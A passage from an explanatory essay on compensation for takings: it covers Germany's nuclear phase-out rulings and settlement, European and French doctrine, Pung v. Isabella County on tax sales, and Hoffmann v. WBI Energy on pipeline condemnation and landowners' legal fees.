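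The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in *Armstrong*, stressing that the Navy had gained what the suppliers lost. The German definition would also exclude the Millers' cedars, which Virginia cut down but didn't keep.

But an owner loses just as much when the state destroys her property as when it keeps it. Under the German definition, even a rule that makes property almost worthless is not an expropriation. The court partly made up for this by requiring parliament to consider especially carefully whether to pay when it removes a specific property right without acquiring it.

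### Which losses counted

The extra allowances from 2010 were the largest loss, and the court held that Germany owed nothing for them. The companies had not earned them through investment or given anything in exchange for them. Parliament had granted them as energy policy and withdrew them within months, before the companies could have reorganized their business around them. The public also stood to gain a great deal, because each plant would close about twelve years sooner.

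The companies objected that Fukushima had revealed nothing new about the safety of German reactors. The court assumed this was true, but held that parliament may respond when the public becomes less willing to accept a risk of this kind. This gives parliament a lot of freedom to change policy, but the court added that a shift in public opinion will often not justify a sudden change that destroys the value of protected investments.

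The allowances from 2002 had much stronger protection, because parliament had granted them to make up for ending the companies' right to run their plants indefinitely. The new closing dates would leave Vattenfall unable to use about 46,000 gigawatt-hours, or 30% of its original allowance, and RWE unable to use between 36,000 and 42,000. RWE's unused share was only 5% to 6% of its allowance, but it equalled about four years of output from one reactor.

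Their competitors E.ON and EnBW had more capacity than they needed to use up their own allowances. They could have bought the unused allowances, but as the only likely buyers they could largely have set the price. The court saw no good reason for treating the companies so differently. Parliament could have avoided the problem by rearranging the closing dates, without delaying the end of nuclear power.

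The German court's reasoning resembles the equal-burdens reading of *Armstrong*. RWE's loss was a small share of what it had, and would probably not have been a taking under the US three-factor test. The court gave more weight to the broken promise and to RWE's competitors having lost nothing comparable.

The court also required an adjustment for money companies had spent on their plants because of the 2010 extension. RWE, for example, said it would have closed its Biblis A reactor in mid-2011 without the extension and spent nothing more on refitting it. Parliament had encouraged such spending and then reversed the extension before the next election.

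Only spending between October 28, 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and the moratorium of March 16, 2011, could qualify for compensation. The governing parties had promised an extension a year before the vote, but the court held that anyone who invested relying on that promise did so at their own risk. The March cutoff limits moral hazard, because a company could not keep spending after the moratorium and expect the state to cover it.

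Protecting this reliance costs much less than protecting the profits a company hoped to make. Suppose a company spent €10 million on a refit that would have earned it €50 million over the extra twelve years. The ruling protects some or all of the €10 million, but not the €40 million of profit. (The figures are invented.)

### Agreeing on an amount

The court let parliament choose the remedy. Parliament could let some plants run longer, make sure companies could sell their unused allowances on reasonable terms, or pay the companies. A payment had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of the loss.

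Parliament's first attempt, in 2018, failed. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that the law had never come into force. It could take effect only if the European Commission approved it or issued a binding statement that no approval was necessary, and the Commission's staff had sent only a non-binding letter.

The court added that the law would not have solved the problem anyway, because it required companies to try to sell their unused allowances on reasonable terms before claiming compensation. The companies couldn't know in advance which terms they had to accept, so they had to either take a bad price or risk getting nothing.

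In March 2021 the government settled with the four companies. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021), set out what each company would receive.

| Company | Unused 2002 allowances (€ million) | Investments made in reliance on the 2010 law (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
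| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

Vattenfall would also receive €181 million from E.ON for some of its allowances. In Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021), its chief executive, Anna Borg, called the deal "a conservative implementation of the court decisions" but acceptable.

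The total was about an eighth of the €19 billion that the companies had reportedly claimed, but the share varied by type of loss. For the unused allowances, the government set a rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour. The environment ministry reported to a parliamentary committee that this rate was based on the estimated profit a typical producer could have made, using market prices and the costs of a real nuclear plant (BMU, 2021). The payment for these allowances was therefore meant to be close to the companies' actual loss. For the investments, the companies received about half of the €280 million they had applied for. They received nothing for the allowances from 2010.

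In 2011, parliament canceled allowances for about 1,804 million megawatt-hours of electricity. Paying for them at €33.22 per megawatt-hour would have cost about €60 billion. This overstates the loss, because the companies would have produced much of the electricity many years later, but even a fraction of that bill might have persuaded Germany to keep its reactors running. Someone worried about fiscal illusion could see this as a reason to charge the government the full price. However, full payment would also have let the companies charge the public for a benefit that parliament had given them a few months earlier.

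In the settlement, the companies dropped their lawsuits. Vattenfall also gave up an international arbitration claim under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. The BMU told the committee that the arbitration had not affected the amount. This is hard to check, because ending the arbitration was part of what the government got for its money. Germany had already spent €25.5 million defending against the claim.

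### Fair balance and equal public burdens

The European Court of Human Rights takes a similar approach when it applies the property clause of the European Convention on Human Rights. It asks whether a state has struck a "fair balance" between the public interest and the owner's rights.

The leading case is *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982). Stockholm held permits to expropriate two properties, one for 23 years and the other for eight. Building bans on both properties lasted even longer. The city never took either property, but the permits made them harder to sell. The European Court of Human Rights found, by ten votes to nine, that the owners had borne "an individual and excessive burden" because they could neither get the periods shortened nor claim compensation. In 1984 it awarded 800,000 kronor to one owner and 200,000 to the other.

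French law starts from the principle that citizens should share public burdens equally. In 1934, to help dairy farmers, France banned cream substitutes that were not made entirely from milk. The company La Fleurette had to stop making Gradine, a product containing milk, peanut oil and egg yolk. Nobody claimed that Gradine was dangerous. In 1938 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that the state must compensate the company, because nothing in the law or the debates over it suggested that parliament had wanted La Fleurette to bear this burden alone.

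The case closely resembles *Miller v. Schoene*, except that La Fleurette was compensated. The French doctrine allows compensation only if the loss is serious and falls on only a few people, and parliament can rule it out by making its intention clear. Successful claims have been rare.

### The trouble with proportionality

The nuclear dispute supports the usual objection to these tests, that nobody can predict the result. Four large companies and a national government, all with expert lawyers, needed ten years, two rulings and a failed law to settle what Germany owed. Even after both rulings, the BMU noted that there was no case law on the amount, the interest or the method of calculation. An ordinary homeowner could hardly afford such a dispute.

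Defenders of partial payment can reply that an all-or-nothing system is also unpredictable, and that its mistakes are more expensive. Suppose a rule costs an owner €10 million and judges disagree about whether the burden is too heavy. If the law offers only full payment or none, she gets €10 million from one judge and nothing from another. If it allows partial payment, a strict judge might give her €4 million and a generous one €6 million. She still can't predict the exact amount, but the difference between judges is €2 million instead of €10 million.

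Partial payment also avoids the sharp difference in treatment that *Lucas* created between total and nearly total losses. German law still has a threshold, because an owner gets nothing if the burden on her is proportionate. But the threshold matters less if an owner just past it can receive a small payment. The sharpest cutoff in the nuclear case depended on dates. A company could seek reimbursement for a refit it paid for the day after parliament voted on the extension, but not for the same refit paid for the day before.

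## Pung v. Isabella County: how much the owner is paid

German courts can approve a payment that covers only part of an owner's loss. American courts normally award fair market value, but in June 2026 the US Supreme Court allowed much smaller payments to people whose homes the government sells to collect unpaid taxes.

### What market value leaves out

The Supreme Court has said that just compensation must leave an owner "made whole" and "in as good position pecuniarily" as if she had kept her property. The second phrase is more accurate, because market value covers only what a buyer would pay.

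Suppose a town takes a house to build a school. The house would sell for $200,000, but the owner wouldn't accept less than $260,000 because she raised her children there and her sister lives next door. The town pays her $200,000, which is full payment under the law. She can buy a similar house elsewhere, but by her own valuation she is $60,000 worse off, and she also has to cover her moving costs.

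The law professor Ilya Somin makes a similar point about small businesses and churches in *Fair Market Value Compensation for Takings is Often too Little* (2026). He notes that a shop may have built relationships with its customers over many years. The market price of the building doesn't include the value of those relationships, which lawyers call goodwill.

The owner also gets no share of the gains from the project. If the site is worth $300,000 to the town, a voluntary sale could happen at any price between $260,000 and $300,000.

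| Price | Owner | Town |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 (market value) | Loses $60,000 | Gains $100,000 |
| $250,000 (market value plus 25%) | Loses $10,000 | Gains $50,000 |
| $280,000 (a possible voluntary sale) | Gains $20,000 | Gains $20,000 |

If the site were worth only $230,000 to the town, the school would do more harm than good, because the owner values her house at $260,000. But the town would still take it, since it would pay only $200,000. Paying market value therefore reduces fiscal illusion but doesn't eliminate it, because part of the owner's loss doesn't appear in the town's budget.

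These errors don't average out across owners. People who value their house at less than its market price have a good reason to sell it, so most owners still living in their homes when the town condemns them probably value those homes at more than the market price.

The main reason to use market value anyway is that, as Calabresi and Melamed argued, nobody can find out an owner's true price, but a court can check market value against recent sales nearby. Somin concedes that market value may often be the least bad option. He adds that owners might lobby to have their property condemned if the government paid too much.

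### What owners in Chicago received

Owners don't always get market value in practice. Munch (1976), in *An Economic Analysis of Eminent Domain*, studied 773 parcels that Chicago acquired for three urban renewal projects between 1962 and 1970. Munch estimated each parcel's market value from sales in similar parts of the city and compared the estimate with what Chicago paid.

The owner of a parcel worth $7,000 got about $5,000, the owner of a $13,000 parcel roughly broke even, and the owner of a $40,000 parcel might get two or three times its value. Munch concluded that eminent domain was in effect a tax on cheap properties and a subsidy for expensive ones.

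Munch attributed the difference between cheap and expensive parcels to the cost of going to court. Every case takes a minimum number of a lawyer's hours, a heavy expense for someone whose building is worth $7,000. The city had to use its own lawyers and get at least two appraisals in every case, so it probably outspent the owners of cheap parcels, while the owners of expensive ones could outspend the city. The city could also deal with several similar parcels in one case. Owners who settled had to bargain with the same court costs in mind, but the difference between cheap and expensive parcels was smaller in settlements than in court. An owner's lawyer typically took a share of whatever was won above the city's final offer. Inverse Condemnation reports on a gas pipeline case about whether just compensation includes lawyers' fees.

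Courts also valued each parcel as of the day the city filed its case, and the city chose when to file. By then, the prospect of condemnation might already have driven away tenants and lowered the parcel's price.

Munch's results depend on estimates of the parcels' market value. Random errors of a fairly simple form in those estimates would not explain the pattern, but Munch could not rule out other kinds of error. Most of the parcels were rented buildings, so the figures may not apply to homeowners. The explanation still seems plausible today because hiring a lawyer remains expensive for someone with a small claim.

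Nicole Garnett, another law professor, thinks scholars have exaggerated how badly owners do. In *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain*, she argues that they have looked at what the Constitution requires rather than what officials do. Officials may avoid property that people are especially attached to, and she discusses evidence that planners rerouted Chicago's freeways in the 1950s to spare Catholic churches. Officials also often have to pay relocation assistance on top of market value, and Garnett adds that the two sides may settle for more than market value.

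This is a good reason not to assume that every owner gets only the legal minimum. But the protections Garnett describes probably work best for people with some political influence. A Catholic parish in Chicago had many members who could vote. In the same city a few years later, the owners of the cheapest parcels in Munch's study got roughly 70% of market value.

### Adding a premium

In 2006, Michigan voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires a government to pay at least 125% of market value when it takes someone's main home for public use. The woman whose house became a school would get $250,000, so her loss would fall from $60,000 to $10,000.

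Owners would find it hard to inflate a fixed percentage, because they don't have to prove how attached they are to the house, but it is a crude measure. Someone who moved in last year and values the same house at $205,000 would get $45,000 more than she lost. Wilhelmina Dery, the lifelong resident in *Kelo*, might have needed far more than an extra 25%. A premium that rose with how long the owner had lived in the house would probably fit better, and a court could verify it just as easily.

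A percentage premium also favors people with expensive homes. At 25%, it adds $20,000 to the price of an $80,000 house and $500,000 to that of a $2 million one, although the second owner is unlikely to be 25 times as attached to her home. And a premium can't make up for a bad valuation. If Chicago had added 25% to the $5,000 it paid for a $7,000 parcel, the owner would have received $6,250, still less than market value. For poorer owners, an accurate appraisal may matter more than a premium.

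Still, a modest premium for homes seems justified. Market value includes nothing for an owner's attachment, which is worth something to nearly everyone who has chosen to stay in her home.

### A $2,242 tax bill

Isabella County, Michigan, took the Pung family's home over a tax bill, and the family ended up with $73,766. If the county had taken the home for a road, the 125% rule might have entitled them to $243,000.

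Scott Pung had bought the house for $125,000 in 1991. Michigan taxes a main home at a lower rate than a second home. In 2010 the local tax assessor decided the family no longer qualified for the lower rate, because she wrongly thought they had to file an updated form. A state tribunal ruled for the family, but the assessor charged them the higher rate again for 2012. With penalties and interest, the extra tax came to $2,241.93.

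In *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), Justice Alito, writing for the Court, said that the family owed the money and refused to pay it. Justice Thomas said that they had never owed it and that, by the family's account, the foreclosure notices reached them only after the deadline.

The county sold the house at auction for $76,008, although it had valued the property at $194,400 for tax purposes. Less than 18 months later, the buyer resold it for $195,000. The county kept all the money from the auction until a federal court ordered it to return everything above the debt.

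In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the Supreme Court had required governments to return such a surplus. A Minnesota county had sold a woman's condo over a $15,000 debt and kept the remaining $25,000, which the Court called a "classic taking" (The ALI Adviser, *Justices Rule Minnesota County Violated Takings Clause*). The Pungs argued that Isabella County owed them more than the surplus because it had taken a $194,400 house. They wanted the house's market value minus the debt, about $118,000 more than they had received.

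### Alito's reasoning

All nine justices agreed that compensation can properly start from the auction price, so that the owner gets only the surplus. The Court relied mainly on history. English and American governments have sold land to collect taxes for centuries, and early American laws required them to return only the surplus. Alito reasoned that tax sales would probably have ended long ago if the Takings Clause had required governments to pay owners market value.

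The Pungs cited old cases in which courts had awarded market value. In an 1879 case, a Massachusetts sheriff sold nine of a taxpayer's cows when seven would have covered the debt, and had to pay market value for the other two. Alito answered that the sheriff had sold separate pieces of property, whereas the county had sold a single house. The distinction is clear but gives odd results. The taxpayer got market value for two cows he should have kept, while the Pungs lost a house worth 87 times their debt and got much less than market value.

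Alito also argued that tax sales differ from eminent domain because owners can usually avoid them by borrowing against the house or selling it themselves. The Pungs had years to do this, whereas a homeowner in the path of a new road has no such choice.

Finally, Alito worried about the cost to governments. In his example, an owner owes $20,000 in tax on a house worth $100,000, and the government sells the house at auction for $60,000.

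| What the owner gets | Payment to the owner | Result for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Auction price minus the debt | $40,000 | Collects $20,000 |
| Market value minus the debt | $80,000 | Loses $20,000 |

Under the second rule, the government would pay a delinquent taxpayer more than it got for her house. Other residents might have to pay higher taxes to cover the loss.

### Thomas and the history of tax sales

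Justice Thomas agreed that history can justify paying less than market value, but he doubted that it justified what Isabella County had done. Officials once had to try to sell an owner's movable goods before they could sell the land for unpaid taxes, a principle Thomas traced to Magna Carta. If the goods weren't enough, officials could sell only as much land as was needed to cover the debt. An owner could sue if officials broke these rules, and the usual award was market value.

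Thomas thought an exception based on history could extend only as far as that history. The county had taken the whole house without first trying to take less, so his "initial impression" was that the Pungs should get market value.

He also rejected the argument that paying market value would make taxes harder to collect. In his view, the clause exists to put the owner's rights ahead of the government's convenience. Justice Gorsuch joined nearly all of this opinion, but also all of Alito's. Thomas did not join the part of Alito's opinion about the cows, eminent domain and the cost to governments.

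### Who should bear the cost of a cheap sale

Somin, who had filed a brief supporting the Pungs, is much harsher. In *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), he objects that none of the precedents Alito cites decided whether owners are entitled to market value. In those cases, the Court said only that an owner must get the surplus. One of them, from 1994, interpreted the Bankruptcy Code rather than the Takings Clause. Somin is right that the precedents leave the question open, though the long history of tax sales gives Alito some support.

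Somin also points out that just compensation normally depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. The Pungs lost a house worth $194,400, however little the county got for it. After the Court heard the case in February, he complained in *Thoughts on the Supreme Court Oral Argument* (2026) that the justices had spent too much time on whether the procedure was fair, since an auction can follow every rule and still bring in far too little.

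The surplus rule also gave Isabella County no financial reason to look for a better price, since it would have collected its $2,242 whether the house sold for $5,000 or $195,000. This is another case of fiscal illusion, because the county chooses how to sell the house but the family bears the cost of a bad sale.

Alito is right that collecting taxes costs money, and it seems fair for the people who didn't pay to bear that cost. *Property Rights v. Taxpayer Rights* (2026) framed the question as how far a town may use cheaper methods that leave delinquent owners worse off. The town could instead sell the house carefully and charge the owner for the sale. Suppose that in Alito's example, selling the house through an agent costs $10,000 and brings in the full $100,000. The government could keep that $10,000 and the $20,000 in tax, and the owner would get $70,000 instead of $40,000. Charging her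 for the sale would also remove the moral hazard of letting owners rely on the county to sell their houses for free.

Somin suggests that states could instead set a minimum bid close to market value. Alito replied that if nobody bid enough, a county might be left with an empty house and no tax money. He accepted that a state legislature could choose such a system but didn't think the Constitution required one. That is a reasonable view of what courts should do, but it lets states with the surplus rule keep selling houses cheaply at the owners' expense.

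### How far the ruling reaches

*Pung* leaves *Tyler* in place but limits how much owners can recover under it. A county must still return the surplus, but the surplus is only what the auction brings in above the debt. According to a brief that Thomas cited, a Nebraska owner's $59,000 property sold for $588 to satisfy a $588 debt. That owner recovers nothing under *Tyler* unless she can show that the sale was unfair.

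*Pung* is also in tension with *Tyler*. In *Pung*, Alito relied on the owner's chance to sell her house before the county did. In *Tyler*, the county argued that the owner could have sold her condo and kept the surplus herself. Chief Justice Roberts rejected that argument, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *County That Kept Tax Sale Surplus Must Face ‘Takings’ Challenge, Justices Say*. One can reconcile the two decisions by saying *Tyler* was about whether the county owed anything and *Pung* was about how much. But if a chance to sell doesn't excuse a county from returning the surplus, it is hard to see why it excuses paying far less than the house was worth.

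Outside tax sales, *Pung* changes little. Alito wrote that fair market value is still the default in eminent domain cases. Courts could already use another measure when market value was too hard to find or would be clearly unjust to the owner or the public. In *Surplus Proceeds, Not Fair Market Value*, the law firm FBT Gibbons tells utilities that they can't use the ruling to justify paying auction prices for land they condemn. In Inverse Condemnation's *Pung Decided* (2026), one of the family's lawyers also reads the holding as limited to tax sales. Governments may still quote Alito's remark that "what is 'just' in one context may not be 'just' in another", but few other practices have as long a history as tax sales. The Court did not say whether its rule covers property that a city sells over other debts, such as Ryan O'Donnell's parking tickets in Chicago.

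Even for tax sales, the Court qualified its approval of the auction price, accepting it "at least when the sale is fairly conducted in light of our country's history", but didn't define a fair sale. The county argued that following state law is enough, while the federal government argued that the sale must also be fair by historical standards. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Jackson, wrote separately to say that the Court had endorsed neither view.

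The Court sent the case back to the Sixth Circuit, which may consider whether the sale was unfair if the family properly raised the point in its earlier appeal. If the Sixth Circuit considers the point and accepts Thomas's account of the old rules, the Pungs could still receive the market value of their house.

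## Hoffmann v. WBI Energy: private companies that may take land

Some private companies, like governments, can take land from owners who don't want to sell. The U.S. Supreme Court is now considering what one of them, a gas pipeline company, owes the ranchers whose land it crossed. The question in *Hoffmann v. WBI Energy Transmission* is whether a private condemnor (a body that uses eminent domain) may pay as little as the federal government could.

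### How a pipeline company gets the power

An interstate pipeline needs one continuous strip of land, so a single owner in the middle can hold up the whole project. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 required companies to get a certificate from a federal regulator confirming that the public needed the pipeline. The Act gave companies no way to make owners sell, so they had to use state law. In *Brief for Petitioners*, the ranchers' lawyers, Braaten, McNamara and colleagues, explain that some states let only utilities with local customers condemn land, and others barred out-of-state corporations from doing so.

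Since Congress amended the act in 1947, a company that has a certificate but cannot agree on a price with an owner has been able to use eminent domain in a federal or state court. In *PennEast Pipeline Co. v. New Jersey* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the company can condemn even land in which a state has an interest.

The company first asks a court to decide what the land is worth. The company alone then decides whether to pay that price and take the land or drop the case because the price is too high. This is a liability rule of the kind Calabresi and Melamed described.

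The 1947 amendment doesn't mention compensation. Both sides in *Hoffmann* agree that the Fifth Amendment sets a minimum, but they disagree about whether a pipeline company must also follow state laws that give owners more.

### Twelve miles in McKenzie County

WBI Energy Transmission belongs to MDU Resources Group, which is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, according to *Respondent's Supplemental Brief* (Hughes, Lyons-Berg and Seidell, 2026). In November 2017, WBI asked for permission to build about 12 miles of pipeline in McKenzie County, North Dakota. It needed easements, which are rights to use a strip of someone else's land for a particular purpose. WBI bought most of them, but Leonard Hoffmann and several other ranchers turned down its offers.

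The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The Supreme Court could soon let pipeline giants steal land* (2026) says that the ranchers objected to the price, not the pipeline, and that WBI's opening offer was roughly half of fair market value. Whether the offer was that low depends on how one values a pipeline easement, which was the two sides' main disagreement.

WBI wanted to compare the market value of each ranch with and without a pipeline under it. The ranchers wanted to use the prices that oil companies without eminent domain had paid for similar easements nearby. These methods can give very different answers. Suppose a ranch would sell for $1,000,000 without the pipeline and $980,000 with it, while oil companies have been paying $80,000 for such an easement. WBI's method gives the rancher $20,000 and the other gives her $80,000. (The numbers are invented.)

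Unlike ordinary market value, the ranchers' method gives an owner some of the gain from the project. WBI could object that the higher price partly reflects the owner's power to hold out, which eminent domain is supposed to remove. But an oil company that can't condemn land can often go around a stubborn owner, so holdout power probably doesn't account for the whole $80,000.

WBI sued in April 2018. The next month, the ranchers agreed to let the company use the land immediately, so it could build while the two sides argued about money. Three years later, the federal district court relied on North Dakota law to rule that the ranchers could present their evidence of other sales. The trial began later that month, and the parties settled on a price before it ended. They did not settle who would pay the ranchers' lawyers.

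North Dakota law lets owners recover reasonable legal fees when someone condemns their land. According to the court orders in the case's *Appendix* (2025), the ranchers' lawyers had billed about 1,300 hours at $115 to $350 an hour, and the ranchers also had expert witnesses to pay. WBI argued that $220,625.52 would be reasonable, but in March 2024 the district court ordered it to pay the full $383,375.76.

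The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, canceled the award in March 2025. Judge Stras reasoned that the Fifth Amendment doesn't require the federal government to pay an owner's lawyers, and that a company using the government's power owes no more than the government would. Four other federal appeals courts had applied state compensation rules to pipeline companies.

### When it costs too much to refuse a low offer

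Legal fees can keep an owner from getting market value. Suppose an easement is worth $100,000 and the company offers $70,000. The owner could win the other $30,000 in court, but her lawyer and appraiser would cost $40,000.

| What the owner does | Owner keeps | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the offer | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Wins in court and pays her own costs | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| Wins in court and the company pays her costs | $100,000 | $140,000 |

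If she must pay her own costs, she should take the $70,000, even if she is certain to win. The company knows this and could offer as little as $61,000. She would still be legally entitled to $100,000, but she would end up with less than the offer if she went to court to collect it. If the company has to pay her costs, an offer of $70,000 could end up costing it $140,000, plus its own legal fees. It would do better to offer $100,000 at the start.

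Munch found this pattern among the owners of Chicago's cheapest parcels. The problem is probably worse for pipeline easements, because the strip of land is often worth little compared with the cost of a trial. Even WBI estimated a reasonable legal bill for a few ranches at more than $220,000.

The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, makes the opposite complaint, that paying owners' fees encourages them to drag out disputes (Sauer, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*). This is a real moral hazard. Suppose the company offers the full $100,000 and the owner demands $110,000. If she will recover her costs whatever happens, she risks little by going to trial, and the company might pay her an extra $5,000 to avoid a $40,000 legal bill.

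A state can reduce this problem without making every owner pay her own lawyer. It could award fees only if the owner wins more than the company's last offer, so an owner who turned down a fair offer would cover her own fees. Judges can also refuse to make the company pay for unnecessary work. The district court in North Dakota reviewed the ranchers' hours and rates before approving them. The Solicitor General's point is therefore a good reason to limit fee awards, but it only weakly supports abolishing them.

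### The arguments in the Supreme Court

The government and WBI both argue that a certified company has the same legal position as the federal government when it takes land. The Solicitor General relies heavily on *PennEast*, which called Congress's grant of power to pipeline companies "categorical". He argues that if Congress gave them the whole power, it also let them pay the usual compensation, and that the Fifth Amendment requires compensation "for the property, and not to the owner".

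He adds that when Congress wants owners paid more, it says so. A 1946 bridge law makes condemnors pay whatever state law requires, and another federal law covers an owner's legal fees if the condemnor loses or drops the case. The Natural Gas Act has no such wording. He also warns that a state opposed to pipelines could set compensation high enough to stop them, the kind of obstruction Congress passed the 1947 amendment to overcome.

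The ranchers reply that Congress was solving the narrower problem that some states wouldn't let pipeline companies condemn land at all, so it let them do so in every state. They argue that nothing suggests Congress also meant to reduce what owners received in states where the companies could already condemn land. Braaten and colleagues point out that state courts in New Mexico, Louisiana and Kentucky kept using state compensation rules after 1947.

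They also argue that the government gets special treatment because it is sovereign. Nobody can make the United States pay more than the Constitution requires unless Congress agrees, which protects the public treasury, but WBI is a private company and its money isn't public. They compare WBI to a federal contractor, which usually has to pay state taxes even though the government doesn't.

Even if WBI loses its claim to be treated like the government, it wouldn't automatically have to pay the ranchers' lawyers, because private parties in American courts normally pay their own. The ranchers also need North Dakota's rule to apply. They say it should because the rule is about what land is worth, and states have always made most of the law about land. They argue that covering an owner's legal costs ensures she receives the full value of her property.

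The government's warning about hostile states is hard to reconcile with experience. Appeals courts have applied state compensation rules to private companies under this law or a similar one since 1980, and the ranchers note that the predicted harm hasn't appeared. A court could also refuse to apply a state rule that singled out pipelines or made them impossible to build, and still apply the ordinary rules that bind every condemnor in the state. The ranchers accept this limit.

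The justices heard the case on November 9, 2026. According to Reason, Justice Thomas, who often sides with property owners, asked whether the federal power really includes "state law trappings of just compensation." Chief Justice Roberts said, "I don't understand why this isn't an easy case." He thought it more efficient for a private developer to get land on the same terms as the government, without paying the owner's lawyers.

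Roberts is right that the company would save money, but that doesn't make the process more efficient. If the owner hires the same lawyer for the same hours, the legal work costs the same whoever pays for it. The only overall saving comes from disputes that never happen because owners can't afford them. Some of those disputes would have been a waste of time, but others would have corrected a low offer.

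Marcellus Drilling News' *Supreme Court* (2026) reported that justices from the left, right and center all challenged the ranchers' position. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket, *Leonard W. Hoffmann, et al., Petitioners v. WBI Energy Transmission, Inc* (2025), showed no decision as of late November 2026. The Court usually decides argued cases by early summer.

A win for WBI would affect more than legal fees, because the question before the Court covers every state rule about compensation in these cases. Virginia's constitution, for example, requires payment for lost profits, and Vermont treats a business as property separate from the land under it. If WBI won, pipeline companies could ignore such rules wherever the Fifth Amendment requires less compensation.

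### Mills and railroads

The ranchers' supporters say that American law has traditionally demanded more from private companies that take land than from governments. Private companies have long taken land, so there is much history to test this claim against, but the evidence is mixed.

Massachusetts passed its first mill act in the early eighteenth century. Under ordinary law, neighbors whose fields a mill dam flooded could have sued for trespass or had the dam removed. The mill acts replaced those remedies with money, often paid yearly. This was generous to the mill owners, who could flood the land without their neighbors' consent and pay over time.

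Some states did make mill owners pay extra. New Hampshire's act of 1868 added 50% to the neighbor's damages, so a farmer whose field lost $1,000 in value received $1,500. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the act in *Head v. Amoskeag Manufacturing Co.* (1885). The extra payment helped cover losses that market value omits, and it gave mill owners a reason to try buying the right to flood the land before relying on the act.

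States also gave early railroads favorable terms. Their charters granted them eminent domain, and many states let them reduce the compensation they owed by any benefit to the owner's remaining land. Suppose a railroad took a $1,000 strip of a farm, and having a railroad nearby raised the value of the rest by $800. The railroad would pay the farmer only $200. A neighbor off the route whose land also rose by $800 would keep the whole gain.

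Voters and politicians came to resent this, and several states wrote stricter terms into their constitutions. Ohio's constitution of 1851 barred corporations from taking a right of way until they had paid the owner in full or deposited the money, "irrespective of any benefit" from their projects. North Dakota put a similar clause in its first constitution, in 1889, but exempted cities. A railroad there had to pay the farmer $1,000 before taking the strip.

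Requiring companies to pay before taking land protected owners if the company went bankrupt, as many railroads did. A city can usually raise taxes to pay what it owes, so there was less reason to make it pay in advance.

Valois, Newell and Kieser (2026), in *Brief Amicus Curiae of Pacific Legal Foundation in Support of Petitioners*, argue that private condemnors also had to reimburse owners for the cost of the legal proceedings. They cite nineteenth- and early twentieth-century legal treatises, and say that statutes and company charters often required the condemnor to pay those costs. They also cite *United States v. Carmack* (1946), in which the Supreme Court said that courts should read a legislature's grant of eminent domain to a company narrowly. Congress passed the pipeline amendment a year later.

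The claim that courts read such grants narrowly is well supported. The broader claim that private companies generally paid more is true of only some states and periods. The early mill acts and railroad charters often favored the company, and the constitutional clauses were a reaction to that. North Dakota's rule on legal fees isn't a special burden on companies either, since the 1905 decision that the courts in *Hoffmann* cite for it involved a school district.

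The history also helps the government in one respect. Where private companies did face stricter terms, those terms were usually written into a statute or constitution. Congress had many such provisions to copy in 1947 and copied none of them. In 1943 the Supreme Court had also ruled that a federal law requiring courts to follow state procedure did not change how much the United States owed for land. The ranchers answer that the 1943 case was about the government's own takings, and that Congress would have expected state law to supply any missing terms when anyone else took land. Both readings are plausible, and the history doesn't settle which is right.

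It does show why a legislature might want to treat companies differently from governments. When a city takes a farm, the farmer and her neighbors can vote against the council, but they have no vote on WBI's board. A company also keeps at least some of what it saves by paying landowners less, so the deterrence argument is stronger for companies than for governments. Levinson's objection that officials respond to votes hardly applies to a business trying to make a profit.

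Federal regulators control the rates that interstate pipelines charge, however, so a company may be able to pass some of its land costs on to customers. Braaten and colleagues concede that low compensation might benefit customers as well as the company. On the beneficiary-pays reading of *Armstrong*, either group is a better choice to pay those costs than the ranchers, who have a pipeline under their land and gain no more from the gas than anyone else.

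### A power line for data centers

The same issue arises with new power lines, which are in greater demand because of the growth of data centers. One of the most disputed projects is the Maryland Piedmont Reliability Project, a line of about 67 miles that would cross Baltimore, Carroll and Frederick counties. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen states and Washington, D.C., chose PSEG, a New Jersey energy company, to build it. PJM says the region needs the line because demand for electricity is growing and old power plants are closing. Much of the new demand comes from data centers, especially in northern Virginia.

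PSEG wants a corridor 150 feet wide, covering about 1,200 acres. Many of the owners along the route are farmers, and some refused to let surveyors onto their land. In June 2025 a federal judge ordered dozens of them to allow the surveys. PSEG cannot condemn any land for the line until Maryland's Public Service Commission approves the project. PSEG applied at the end of 2024, and in 2025 the commission scheduled its decision for early 2027.

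If the commission approves the line, PSEG will have to pay the owners for easements on their land. It can then recover that money, along with the rest of the line's cost, from electricity customers across PJM's region. The data centers will pay part of it through their electricity bills, but so will households that have nothing to do with them, including some of the farmers whose land the line crosses.

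This makes compensation a weaker deterrent. A utility that can recover the price of land from its customers has much less reason to look for a cheaper route, and the data center companies don't have to weigh the farmers' losses when they decide where to build. The commission can reject a wasteful line, but it has to find the waste on its own.

Federal law already settles the *Hoffmann* question for some interstate power lines. A 2005 law lets certain builders with a federal permit condemn land, and it defines just compensation as fair market value, including any damage to the owner's remaining land. The ranchers say this shows that Congress knows how to set aside state rules when it wants to. The Solicitor General says Congress was only making sure that courts didn't repeat an earlier mistake.

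PSEG is seeking permission from Maryland, so that definition doesn't cover its line. Even full payment to landowners under Maryland law wouldn't make the data centers bear the cost of the land they need. The takings clause requires that the owner be paid but doesn't determine which electricity customers pay, so federal regulators would have to change how PJM divides the bill.

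## Michigan's MiDAS: an automated system that seized money by mistake

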